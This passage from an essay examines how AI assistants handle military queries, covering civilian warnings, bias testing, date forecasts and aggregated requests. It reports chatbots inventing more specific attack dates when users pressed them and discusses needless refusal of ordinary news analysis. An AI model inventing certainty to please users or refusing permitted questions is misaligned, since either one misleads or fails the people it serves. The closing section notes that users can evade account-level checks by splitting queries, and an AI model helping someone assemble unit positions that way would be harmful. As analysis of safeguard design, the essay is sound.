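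Following the rule can leave civilians without a warning in the last hour before an attack. The researchers who saw a traffic jam form near Belgorod had information that could have sent people to shelter, but it concerned the present location of a Russian unit. An assistant could handle this with a narrow exception for immediate danger to civilians. It could tell people in the area to take cover because of credible reports that an attack is beginning, without giving the unit's position, which they need less than the warning itself. But anyone who accepts this exception for Kharkiv has to accept it for Tehran, where an air defence officer could read the same message.

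A limit on live tracking that applied equally to every state would still block more answers about American forces than about, say, Myanmar's army, because English-language reporters and hobbyists follow American forces unusually closely. Developers can at least check that the assistant isn't adding its own bias by sending it otherwise identical questions with the states' names swapped. If it refused 30 percent of questions about one state and 20 percent about another, testers would need about 290 questions on each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

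### Inventing a date and refusing the news

An assistant should not make its forecast more specific just because a user keeps asking. When a newspaper pressed four chatbots in February 2026, their answers became more specific although nothing new had happened. If an attack is certain to come on one of twelve equally likely days, raising the probability of a particular day to 50 percent takes evidence that is eleven times as likely to appear if the attack is coming that day as if it is not. A user's asking a fifth time or typing in capital letters is equally likely in both cases, so it should not change the estimate.

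A good assistant would repeat its estimate and explain what kind of new information would change it. It could also give the range of dates it cannot tell apart, which is more useful than a single date with a warning because people tend to remember the date and forget the warning. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its *Model Spec*, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Testers could check whether a model follows such guidance by repeating a question more insistently each time without adding new facts. If the model follows it, its stated probabilities should barely change.

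Inventing a precise date for an operation does harm whether the date proves right or wrong. If it is wrong, a family may return home too early or a nervous government may act on it. If it happens to be right, users will trust the next date more than they should.

The opposite failure is to refuse ordinary news analysis because it mentions troops. A student who asks why carriers matter, or a voter who asks whether the president's account of a deployment makes sense, poses no danger to any crew. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic warns against refusing reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms and against assuming bad intent on thin evidence. A user who is refused may also turn to an anonymous account that posts rumours, or to a betting price, and won't learn from either how weak the evidence is.

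Partial answers avoid much of this. In September 2025, OpenAI changed its guidance from refusal to "safe completion", in which a model gives the help it safely can and says where it stops. OpenAI expected this to make responses more helpful and transparent. If a user asks when a strike will come, an assistant could explain what the talks, the deployments and past crises suggest about the coming month, then add that it doesn't predict the hour or follow individual units. The user learns most of what the evidence can support and knows what the answer leaves out.

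A developer who carelessly corrects one of these two failures can cause the other. Training a model never to disappoint a persistent user encourages it to invent dates, while training it to avoid anything military makes it refuse to discuss the day's news. A fair test would therefore include both requests for dates the model cannot know and harmless questions about the news, with the results for each reported separately.

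### Requests that add up

All of these judgements assume that the assistant can see what the user is doing. Someone could ask about a port on Monday, a type of aircraft on Tuesday and the weather over a strait on Wednesday, each in a separate conversation, and then combine the answers without the assistant's help. No single conversation would show the purpose. Companies face the same difficulty when they try to stop people from using models to identify anonymous writers.

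Earlier conversations could help reveal a person's intentions in some cases. A company could notice that one account had asked for the same unit's current position forty times, even if each request was polite and came in a new conversation. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has guidance on how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand a person's intentions. Anthropic monitors for policy violations and forbids people to coordinate malicious activity across several accounts.

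But to detect that a user is piecing together information about a fleet, a company has to build a profile of that user. The same series of questions might come from a novelist, a graduate student or a sailor's father. If companies treated every military question as a possible part of such an effort, they would put many innocent people under suspicion and discourage them from learning about a war that affects them.

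A developer can reduce the problem by reserving account-level checks for a few severe patterns, such as repeated attempts to locate one unit, and letting the assistant answer everything else based on the evidence in the conversation. This will miss people who spread their questions over several companies or run a downloaded model on their own computer. It is more likely to catch someone who asks the assistant to merge the pieces or keep the picture up to date, because that request reveals what they are assembling. A patient user can avoid making that request by combining the pieces by hand, as Edward Porter Alexander's side did with Northern newspapers and a table.
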